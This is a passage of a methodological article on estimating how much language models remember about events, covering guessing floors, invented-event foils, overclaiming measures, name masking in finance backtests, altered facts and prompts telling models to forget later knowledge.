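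The difference $a - g$ is also worth reporting. It measures recall in the counterfactual sense, which is how much lower a model would score if it had never read the relevant texts. In the first example, the difference is 48 percentage points. The model has stored 60% of the answers, but it would have guessed a fifth of those anyway, which accounts for the 12-point gap between the two figures. Someone checking whether a developer removed data needs the 48-point difference, while someone estimating how much a model has stored needs the 60% figure.

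### What the correction assumes

The formula applies one floor to every question, which causes errors when the facts a model has stored are also the easiest to guess, as famous facts often are. Suppose half the questions have a floor of 40% and the other half a floor of zero, so the average is 20%. A model that has stored all of the guessable half and a fifth of the other half has stored 60% of the answers. It scores 60%, and the formula returns 0.50. If it has instead stored all of the unguessable half and a fifth of the guessable half, it has again stored 60% of the answers, but it scores 76% and the formula returns 0.70. A tester can reduce this error by grouping questions with similar floors, for example by kind of event, and correcting each group separately.

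The formula also assumes that stored answers are right. If a model has stored an early report that turned out to be false, it will answer wrongly where a guess might have been right. With a floor of 20%, a model that has stored right answers to 60% of the questions and wrong answers to another 10% scores 66%, and the formula returns 0.58 instead of 0.60.

The assumption about background knowledge is harder to satisfy. Ideally, the floor would be the score of the same model trained without only the texts that state the answers. For events after its cutoff, the model also lacks everything else from the period, such as the list of candidates, the polls and the results of earlier rounds. It will probably guess worse than it would about an old event for which only the result was missing. The measured floor is then too low, and $r$ is too high.

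A negative $r$ means the model did better on the unseen questions. This could be due to sampling error or poor matching, so a tester should report the negative value instead of replacing it with zero.

### Sources of a floor

Models can score far above chance, which is 25% with four options, even when they can only guess. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects such as physics and law, and mark one option as correct. Models answering these questions picked the marked option 54% of the time, although there was nothing to know. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it.

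In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was usually the longest, but this explains only part of the result. Zhou and colleagues also guessed at 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models, so people who judge for themselves how guessable a question is may set the floor too low. Questions about real facts leave less room for such cues, because the writer cannot choose which option is right. Still, a model may write the wrong options, and another model may be good at spotting them. If a model scores 68%, a floor of 25% gives $r = 0.57$ and a floor of 54% gives $r = 0.30$. The floor therefore has to be measured, usually in one of four ways.

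| Source of the floor | What it holds constant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched events after the cutoff | The kind of event and the wording | Background knowledge of the period, and guesses the model withholds because the event is recent |
| An older model on the same questions | The questions | The newer model's greater skill at guessing |
| Invented events | The wording, with no chance of having read the answer | Real background, and any true answer to score against |
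| The same options with the question removed | The answer options | Everything a model could infer from the question |

All four tend to give a floor that is too low, so corrected estimates of stored knowledge tend to be too high.

The most direct way to measure guessing is to ask the same question about matched events before and after the model's training cutoff, such as who won a prize last year and who won it this year, if the cutoff falls between them. Comparisons across dates also have to allow for recency, because models are less accurate about recent events even when their training data cover them.

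Using an older model removes the problem of matching, but it may be a poor substitute for a newer one. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, even large models from before ChatGPT, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, could not find the marked options, so a floor taken from one of them would have missed the cues that later models used. Newer models also recognize more names. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measure the share of 36 models that can state a specific fact about a person, tool or event, and find that this share rises by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 a year across generations of models. One way to correct for these differences is to give both models questions about events that neither can have seen, and add the difference in their scores to the older model's floor.

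Removing the question measures how much the options give away. A related check is to calculate what a strategy with no understanding would score. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports such scores beside its main results. On one set of yes-or-no questions about Indian shares, always answering "no" scored 72.5%, so a model's score of 75% would have been little evidence of understanding. These baseline scores depend on the mix of questions. Aggarwal had set a target of 42 on a truthfulness scale, but declining every question scored 50 on a set in which three quarters of the questions were unanswerable.

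### How refusals distort the floor

A model that declines to answer scores nothing for guesses it could have made. In LLMLagBench, the Polish version of Mistral Small earned full marks on 7.9% of the 252 questions about events after the cutoff. But Pęzik and colleagues found that the original model attempted only 15 questions and got all of them wrong, so its measured floor is zero.

Getting all 15 wrong does not show that the original model is worse at guessing. With a 7.9% chance of success on each attempt, it would still get all 15 wrong about 29% of the time. The result is compatible with a success rate as high as 18%.

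Refusals don't bias the correction if a model declines equally often whenever it lacks the answer, because they then lower $a$ and $g$ consistently. They do bias it if the model declines because of the event's date. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of the LLMLagBench questions about events before its scores first dropped and 77% of those about events after the last drop. Suppose a model guesses freely about old events, with a 50% success rate, but declines nine out of ten questions about new ones. The measured floor is then 5% instead of 50%, and an accuracy of 68% on the old events gives $r = 0.66$ instead of 0.36.

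The best remedy is to require an answer to every question in both sets. LLMLagBench's instruction not to speculate suits its purpose of finding a cutoff, but it makes the scores after the cutoff a poor estimate of what guessing earns. If a model declines even when told to guess, the tester can give a range for the floor. For the lower end, the tester counts refusals as wrong. For the upper end, the tester assumes the model would have done as well on the declined questions as on those it attempted. This upper end is probably too high, because models are likely to attempt the easier questions.

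### Invented events as foils

A question about an invented event has no correct answer, so a model cannot legitimately score by answering it. Researchers sometimes train models on invented events, but in an evaluation these events serve as foils, which are invented items mixed in with real ones. Foils show how often a model claims knowledge it cannot have and which answers it gives by default.

Suppose a tester asks which party won a by-election in a real constituency, and the model correctly answers "Labour". The tester then asks the same question about a constituency that does not exist. If the model answers "Labour" again, its first answer may have been a default too. With many such pairs, the tester can estimate a floor, $g$. The model must answer every question, and the tester marks each reply about an invented event against the right answer for its real counterpart. If the two match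 for 30% of the invented events, $g$ is about 0.30.

A matching pair does not prove that the model lacked the fact, since a remembered answer can coincide with the default. The invented event may also resemble the real one too closely. In *PhantomBench*, which tests models on 62,411 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) noticed that models sometimes replace an invented term with a real one without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, a model may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which exists. Similarly, a model might mistake an invented by-election for the real one and give the answer it remembers, and the tester would then count memory as guessing. It helps to pair each real event with several invented ones that have quite different names, because a true default should appear for all of them.

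### Overclaiming and sensitivity

Psychologists have used foils, or invented items, with people for decades. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues asked 137 students to rate their familiarity with 150 items, such as historical names, books and scientific terms, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). One in five items was a foil designed to look like a plausible member of its category. If any rating above 0 counts as a claim, the students claimed to know 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils.

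Some earlier researchers had simply subtracted one percentage from the other. Paulhus and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell real items from foils from how readily they claim to know things. With $H$ as the share of real items claimed (hits) and $F$ as the share of foils claimed (false claims), sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The readiness to claim is measured by the criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, which is lower for people who claim more. Students with higher sensitivity tended to do better on an IQ test, while those who claimed more readily tended to score higher on narcissism. Warning students that some items did not exist made them claim less.

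The same distinction applies to language models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model may make things up because it cannot tell what it knows from what it doesn't, or because it answers too readily. Suppose one model claims to know 80% of real events and 20% of invented ones. Its sensitivity is $0.84 - (-0.84) = 1.68$. Another claims to know 95% of real events and 60% of invented ones, so its sensitivity is $1.64 - 0.25 = 1.39$. The second model claims to know more of the real events but is worse at telling them from invented ones.

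The correction for guessing ranks these two models in the opposite order. With the rate of false claims as the floor, it gives $(0.80 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.75$ for the first and $(0.95 - 0.60)/0.40 = 0.88$ for the second. The measures disagree because they assume different things about memory. The correction assumes that a model has either stored an event or not, and that it claims to know unstored real events at the same rate as invented ones. Signal detection assumes that both real and invented events are familiar to varying degrees, and that the model claims to know any event whose familiarity exceeds some threshold.

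A tester can check which assumption fits better by giving the model several instructions, from "answer only if certain" to "always guess", and plotting hits against false claims. The points lie on the straight line $H = r + (1 - r)F$ if the correction's assumption holds, and on a curve that starts at zero and rises steeply before flattening if the signal detection assumption holds. Paulhus and colleagues obtained several points from each student by raising the minimum rating that counted as a claim, and averaged the results. Without such a check, reporting $H$ and $F$ themselves is safest, since anyone can calculate either measure from them.

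Sensitivity is also awkward to calculate for models that make almost no errors, because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. The usual repair adds half a claim to the count and one item to the total, so that

$$F^* = \frac{\text{false claims} + 0.5}{N + 1},$$

with $N$ the number of foils. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people recognize AI teammates. However, the repaired score depends on the length of the test. For a model that never claims a foil, $z(F^*)$ is $-2.33$ with 50 foils and $-3.29$ with 1,000, so its sensitivity rises by almost 1 although its behavior is the same. Only tests with the same number of foils are comparable in this respect.

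A test of event knowledge should include real events obscure enough for the model to miss some. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found hit rates near 100% for every model, so the differences in sensitivity came only from false alarms.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), an early attempt to use the questionnaire on a language model, faced both limits. It reports that a GPT model scored perfectly in the first two rounds, after which the researchers stopped using the questionnaire. The score may reflect good judgment, but the questionnaire was already two decades old, so the model may have read about the foils during training.

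### What tests with fabricated items have found

More recent tests use newly invented items, and many models make false claims about them. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to create invented ones, including names for 3,567 elections, 1,854 strikes and other social issues, and 680 accidents. The table shows how often models answered as if the invented thing existed, for a subset of 1,200 events, works and places.

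| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B said North Tarrytown, New York. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rarely said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but it gave a location for four in five of them. A false-claim rate for one kind of question therefore cannot be used as the rate for another. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. The models they tested recognized that many concepts were made up when asked about them directly, but still answered multiple-choice questions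 about them.

Llama 3.1 8B looks best in the table, but it also declined relatively many questions about things that do exist. Some of its low rate therefore comes from a general tendency to decline questions, which is why tests that use foils also need real items.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models, with reasoning switched off, on 750 questions about fabricated items and 750 about events after the cutoff. The models answered 4.8% of the questions about later events correctly and without hedging. This is a useful indication of the floor for open questions, but it is probably too low because it leaves out questions the models declined and correct answers they hedged. On the fabricated items, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.93 on a measure that combines restraint with confidence, where 1 is best.

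Two features of the study make the result for fabricated items less certain. First, an automatic classifier sorted the answers, and on a sample of 560 it found 14 percentage points fewer refusals and hedged answers than human coders did, so it overstated how often the models fabricated. Second, the fabricated items had no matched answerable questions to check whether the models were declining everything. Şenol and colleagues did include such a control for questions about a document with one value blacked out. Models held back in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when the researchers restored it, so they were not declining everything there.

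Invented names score near zero when a test requires more than a plausible answer. Li and Shi count a name as recognized only if the model states a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the question. On their scale from 0 to 1, invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less. Invented research papers scored 0.06 because a descriptive title allows good guesses about the contents, and Li and Shi subtract this floor where it matters. Real bronze medalists from China's 2009 informatics olympiad scored 0.02, which is within the range for invented names and so is no evidence that any of the models knew them.

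Models also did well when they could compare names. Li and Shi asked three leading models which of two names they knew more about, where one name was invented and the other was real and known to the model. The models chose the invented name in only one of 684 pairs. They might still try to answer a question about the invented name on its own, as the table above suggests.

### Matching foils to real events

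A foil is a fair control only if the model's lack of memory of it is the only reason to treat it differently. Wording is the easiest part to match. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the named entity in a real question with an invented one of the same type and keeps every other word. Without such matching, small differences in wording can decide the result. In Aggarwal's tests, the word "will" appeared in every unanswerable question in three subject areas and in none of the answerable ones, so a model could have separated them perfectly by that word alone. Aggarwal built a further set of questions to remove this cue.

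Invented names have to sound as plausible as real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates names that sound invented, as in "What is the capital of Karvistan?", from plausible ones, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" It also includes real places with unusual names, such as Vanuatu, which can reveal when a model rejects a name because of how it sounds.

Invented events also need as much detail as real ones. Jung and Gonen had two people rate 60 invented names and 12 rare real ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The invented names averaged 2.64 for how specific they sounded, compared with 3.62 for the real ones. For plausibility, the averages were 3.71 and 4.29. That difference was not statistically significant, but 12 real names are too few to show that the two groups are equally plausible. Some of the invented names are odd, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "triathlon at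 the Shooting Championships". A model may decline a question about these because the name looks like a mistake, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a believable event. Giving each invented event a place, a date and the same kind of participants as its real counterpart would help.

Fame is the hardest property to match, because nobody has written about an invented event. Li and Shi tested 258 real news events from 2021 to 2023 and found that recognition rose from 0.61 among the tenth with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 0.95 among the tenth with the most. A model can reasonably reject an invented presidential election because a real one would have appeared in its training data, but this reasoning doesn't work for an invented village council election. Evaluations should therefore pair foils with obscure real events. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the rates at which models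 declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with the rates for rare real things (0.78) and much less with the rates for common ones (0.31). For famous events, real events after the cutoff with similar news coverage provide a better floor.

The tester must also check that the foil does not exist. Jung and Gonen searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents for their invented names and discarded 28% of the names because they were already in use. A later web search of part of the final set found that another 4.6% seemed to exist. *HalluLens* (2025), which tests models on invented names for things such as animals, plants and medicines, also checks the names with a web search. Well-known fictional characters are not suitable foils because a model has probably read about them in training, so *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*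 (2025) treats them separately from newly invented names.

Foils that the model mistakes for real should stay in the test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) removed names that its model could not correctly classify as real or not, which is reasonable in a study of how to change a model's beliefs. In an estimate of false claims, doing so would remove the errors the tester wants to count. A tester should finalize the list of foils before running the model and write new ones for later models, since published foils can end up in training data.

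## Changing the question: hidden names, altered facts and instructions to forget

A tester can use a real event instead of an invented one, change one thing in the question and see whether the answer changes. This counterfactual control requires access only to the prompt, the text a model receives. The tester can hide names so that the model cannot connect the question to what it has read, alter a fact so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, or tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

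### Hidden names

Most work on hiding names comes from finance, where researchers test whether a model can predict share prices from old news and have to guard against it remembering what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a headline saying that Google will announce its third-quarter results for 2019 the next day. The headline is neutral, but a model that remembers the poor results may classify it as bad news.

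Glasserman and Lin replaced each company's name and its main products with "Blahblahblah", as in "Blahblahblah 4Q Profit Falls as Overseas Unit Struggles Amid Pandemic". They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. A simulated trader then bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

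| Headlines | Period | Original | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

In the period covered by the training data, trading on the original headlines earned less than trading on headlines with the company names hidden. It should have earned more if remembered returns had helped. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company distracts the model, and that this reduced returns more than memory raised them. For example, GPT-3.5 classified Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan as bad news for Allergan when the headline included the name, and as good news when the name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first,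 but the deal collapsed six months later, and the model's training data may have included reports of the collapse.

This comparison gives only the net effect of showing the names, so a larger distraction could hide a useful memory. The period after the training cutoff helps separate the two, because GPT-3.5 cannot remember returns from then. For the web headlines, showing the names lowered returns by 5.9 basis points a day before the cutoff and raised them by 5.2 after it, so the effect was 11.1 points worse before the cutoff. For Thomson Reuters, showing the names lowered returns by 3.1 points before and 6.2 after, so the effect was 3.1 points better before the cutoff. Judging by the published test statistics, the first difference is about two standard errors from zero and the second is less than one. Neither is good evidence that memory inflated the returns, and the first suggests that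 knowledge of the future was misleading.

The replacement also left clues. One headline hid Microsoft and Xbox but kept the name of Microsoft's game *Halo Infinite*. Another hid Xilinx but still named AMD, which was in merger talks with it. Engelberg and colleagues therefore developed "entity neutering". A language model hides identifying terms and rewrites the text until a second model no longer recognizes the company. According to an abstract published by Universidad de Chile, ChatGPT and other models then identified the companies in a sample of over 500,000 news articles no more often than chance.

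Longer documents are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, used the same approach on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium ones and 31% by small ones. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from a text without names, dates or figures.

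Hiding dates worked no better. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right year 98.5% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. It also gave the next trading day's level of the S&P 500 share index with an average error of about 1%. The paper lists this error as 0.01%, but the column probably contains fractions rather than percentages, because it also lists 0.22% for headlines after the cutoff, a period for which GPT-4o's errors for the index averaged 17% in another test.

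*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used earnings calls. GPT-4o-mini identified 67% of the companies when names and figures were simply replaced, but only 9% when the text was masked and rewritten. That is far below the rates Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with the larger GPT-4o. The samples also differ, but a tester should check a disguise with the model under test, since a weaker model may miss clues that the tested model would notice.

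Recognizing a company does not prove that the model used a remembered outcome. In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues grouped a company's masked headlines by month. GPT-4o named the company for 21% of the groups from before its cutoff and 29% of those from after it, though the later sample had only 133 groups. The model cannot have read the later headlines in training, so it must have recognized those companies from what it knew of their business.

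Thoroughly hiding names and numbers can also remove information that a legitimate forecaster would use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but sensible cost control at a profitable technology company. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same.

They measured the loss from masking on 2,488 calls held after the models' cutoff, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. A one-standard-deviation rise in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade when it read the full text, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points when it read the two masked versions. Once the analysis included the full-text estimate, the masked estimates added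 no detectable information.

A lower score on masked text is weak evidence that memory inflated the original score, because masking can also remove useful information. The abstract on entity neutering treats the difference between the scores on original and masked text as an upper bound on the effect of memory. Lost information increases that difference, but distraction of the kind Glasserman and Lin describe could make it smaller than the effect of memory, so it may not be an upper bound.

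Researchers still use masking, but with more checks. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, hides the company's name and the share price the analyst expects. It compares four versions of each report: the original, one with only the name hidden, one with only the price hidden, and one with both hidden. The reports keep their other forecasts and explanations, which preserves useful information but leaves more clues to the company's identity.

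### Altered facts

Altering a fact makes the remembered answer differ from the one the prompt implies. For the Biden-Xi meeting, a tester could write: "The APEC leaders will meet in San Francisco in the week of November 26, 2023. On what day will Biden meet Xi?" The real summit was two weeks earlier. A model that relies on the prompt should name a day in the stated week, such as November 29. If it answers November 15, it is using what it learned in training.

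Even then, the model may have inferred the day from the real week of the summit, so a tester who wants to isolate recall of the date must also rule out that inference. An answer of November 29 is also inconclusive, because it shows that the model can infer a date from a schedule, but the model may still remember the true date.

The best-known early use of this method tested skills instead of facts. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the usual rules of eleven tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, instead of base 10, where it is 89. GPT-4 and other models of the time did consistently worse under the unfamiliar rules, though often better than chance. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models understood the new rules.

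Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that a later study, Levy (2024), altered financial statements and found that models' predictions became no better than chance, which led Levy to suspect that the models had been remembering outcomes. But the altered figures may be inconsistent with each other, which would also mislead an analyst who wasn't relying on memory. Making the same changes to statements from after the models' training cutoff would show how much of the drop in accuracy is unrelated to memory.

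The altered world usually conflicts with other facts the model has learned. A summit in the week of November 26 contradicts every report of the real one, so the model could reasonably treat the date as a typo. A larger change, such as a different winner of a presidential election, would affect thousands of other facts and leave it unclear which still hold. The model may then fail because the scenario is confusing, even if it has no stored answer to the question.

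It helps to say that the scenario is imaginary, ask the model separately which week the leaders meet, and keep only the trials where it answers that correctly. The tester can then ask the same question about invented summits. If the model names a day in the stated week for 80% of the invented summits but only 50% of the real ones with altered dates, the shortfall of 30 percentage points suggests that knowledge of the real events interfered. If most of the wrong answers are the real dates, memory is the likely cause, but if they are scattered, the model probably found the altered question harder. The shortfall may understate what the model remembers, because a model that knows the real date can still follow the prompt.

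Small changes to obscure facts cause fewer clashes. In Sarkar and Vafa's election test, a model read two candidates' biographies and picked the more likely winner. The test could be adapted by swapping the candidates' names. A model that picks the same name before and after the swap is relying on the name, while one that picks the same biography is relying on the description.

### Instructions to forget

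The easiest change is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended on December 31 of a given year. For anything later, the prompt included the instruction "You must assume you have never learned them before." They tested three kinds of knowledge.

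| Subset | Questions | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year do the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that the pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The model had to ignore an event that the question didn't mention, and it usually failed. Forecasting tests have the same difficulty, since a question about an election does not list everything the model must ignore.

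The other two success rates are easier to reach than they look. On the semantic subset, an answer counted as a success if it was even slightly closer to the old meaning than the model's usual answer was, so random changes in wording could produce a success about half the time. On the factual subset, success meant switching to the other of two options, which a model can do without forgetting anything.

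This may explain why models built for reasoning did much better on the counterfactual subset. With the main prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the subset's questions and DeepSeek-V3 on 15%. A model that knows about the pandemic can work out that the tester wants "2020", as a historian could, but this is not the same as forecasting without the knowledge.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on all its data, and $\theta_t$ those it would have had if the data had stopped at date $t$. A researcher wants the forecast

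$$Y^*_t = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q),$$

where $\delta$ picks the answer to question $Q$ that the model scores highest. The researcher sees only $\delta_\theta(Q, P)$, the answer of the fully trained model when the prompt includes an instruction $P$ to forget. If this answer is right, the model may have forecast well or remembered the outcome. If it is wrong, the model may have made an honest mistake or imitated one. Without further assumptions, the answer reveals nothing about $Y^*_t$.

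Evaluators can still detect when a model fails to follow the instruction, because a model that obeys it should not be implausibly accurate about events after the stated date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. For the quarters from 2011 to its real cutoff, it was right 98% of the time about whether growth exceeded 2.5%. After the real cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, though on only six quarters.

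The 98% applies when the instruction was only in the system message, which developers use for standing instructions. When the user's message repeated it, GPT-4o declined 38 of 51 questions and was right on 69% of the rest. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that wording also matters, with models leaking less when the prompt forbids later information outright than when it contains only "Assume today is May 1, 2009".

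Telling a model to ignore later information can reduce leakage but make its forecasts less sensible. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the share prices of seven large technology companies one year after a stated date. They counted a forecast as leaked if it was within 3% of the true price and GPT-4o could recall that price when asked directly. An explicit ban on later information cut leakage from 87% to 7%, but partly because GPT-4o gave poor forecasts, whose average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491. When Liu and colleagues instead asked for notable research papers published before a given date, the ban did not reduce leakage, which was 82% without it and 86% with it.

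These were models from 2024, but newer ones leak too. *TEMPO* (2026) tests several ways to prevent leakage by having two Qwen models rank shares as of a past date. When the only safeguard was an instruction about the date, the models cited closing prices from after that date, and their leakage rates were 5.4% and 12.7%.

### Simulated and true ignorance

The most direct way to test whether such an instruction makes a backtest fair is to compare it with real ignorance. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest model cutoff, and the outcomes of the other 276 became known only after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models' Brier scores should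 have been about the same on both sets.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The remaining gap in Brier score was 0.010 for business and 0.111 for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress.

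Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The three models built for reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the other six, both when they answered directly (0.086 against 0.064) and when they wrote out their reasoning (0.097 against 0.067). Yet slightly more of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events (98.8% against 98.2%). The absence of such references is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is free of leakage.

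The later questions might have been harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The 0.011 difference is about 15% of the average remaining gap for models that answered directly. However, the human forecasts date from the first two weeks after each question opened, whereas the models were instructed to answer as if it were the start of 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have been forecasting less than a year and a half ahead for the earlier set and more than two years ahead for the later one. It would probably have done worse on the later set for that reason alone, so the 52% may overstate the failure.

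A comparison on questions from late 2024 avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past the events, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so greater general skill does not explain its lead on the earlier questions. The comparison is still between two different models, and Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If its training data thinned out before the end of 2024, the difference in scores understates the leakage.

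### Prompts that restate the cutoff

A more recent method seems to suppress later knowledge better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the main prompt used by Gao and colleagues. The model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff, then a sentence about relevant events it may use, with their years. On the counterfactual questions, these steps raised the share of right answers from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its share of right answers to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

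These results are not comparable with the earlier ones. With the same prompt and a similar definition of success, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the counterfactual questions in the study by Gao and colleagues and on 57% here. Asai and colleagues used four answer options instead of two and included only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

Some of the answers counted as right are also doubtful. One question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a cutoff of 2010. The expected answer is Morocco, which Equatorial Guinea later replaced as host. But African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model that had truly forgotten everything after the cutoff could only guess.

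Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The two added steps raised the average success rate from 72% to 90%. However, the right answer was always "no", so a model could have scored 100% by giving that answer every time. Including events from before the cutoff would have revealed such a model. The researchers did not test forecasting, so it is unknown whether their prompt would narrow the gap that Li and colleagues found. They concede that the prompt cannot guarantee true forgetting.

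### Which change supports which conclusion

All three changes can reveal that memory is at work, but none can prove that it is absent.

| Change | Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | The model identifies the company or date | The disguise failed for that text | Whether the model used the outcome |
| Hidden names | The model does well on text it cannot identify | It can probably make use of the text itself | Whether other clues led it to the outcome |
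| Altered facts | The model understands the change but keeps the real answer | The answer came from training | Whether it was stored or inferred from other stored facts |
| Altered facts | The model gives the new answer | It can infer an answer from the prompt | Whether it also remembers the real one |
| Instruction to forget | The score is far better than on similar unseen events | The instruction failed | How the model would have done without the knowledge |
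| Instruction to forget | The score is as poor as on unseen events | The instruction changed the answers | Whether the model forecast honestly or imitated ignorance |

Hiding names is the most useful of the three for a backtest, provided the tester also runs original and masked versions of events from after the cutoff to measure how much information the masking removes. Altering facts is better for testing whether a model relies on the prompt or on its training. Telling a model to forget is a reasonable way to get answers that suit a historical period, but a good score under that instruction is not evidence of forecasting skill.

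## Comparing models that saw the fact with models that did not

Changing the question leaves the answer in the model's training data, so the most direct test is to train some models with the fact and others without it, then compare their answers. An item's counterfactual memorization score is the difference between the two groups' average performance on that item.

Suppose a tester trains eight copies of a small model and gives four of them articles about who won an invented mayoral election. When the tester asks each copy many times which candidate won, these four are right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The other four can only guess from the candidates' names, and they are right 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The averages are 85% and 25%, so the score is 0.60.

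The definition uses averages because models trained on the same data still differ, for example in the random numbers from which training starts. In this example, comparing one model from each group could give any result from 0.30 to 0.90. Zhang and colleagues considered a single pair too noisy to measure the effect of one document. They trained 400 models, about 100 of which had seen any given document, so they could use the same 400 for every document. To check whether 400 were enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models. The rankings agreed closely once each group had about 96 models.

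Two models are enough if a tester only wants the average effect over thousands of facts, because chance differences on single facts largely cancel out. Any difference in general skill between the models still has to be removed. *LeakScale* (2026), which measures how much exposure to test questions changes a score, does this by assigning families of questions to complementary groups. In the simplest version, model A trains on the first half of the facts and model B on the second half. If A scores 70% and B 30% on the first half, and B scores 66% and A 34% on the second, the differences are 40 and 32 points. Averaging them removes A's four-point advantage in general skill and gives 36 points as the effect of having seen the facts.

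A tester who uses real facts has to withhold every text that states them. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a training article about a Butterball turkey recall also helped models predict another outlet's report of it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that a public model used as the starting point may already have seen the test questions, so further training on them measures only the effect of additional exposure. Planting invented events avoids both problems because the only texts about them are the ones the tester wrote.

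### Planted invented events

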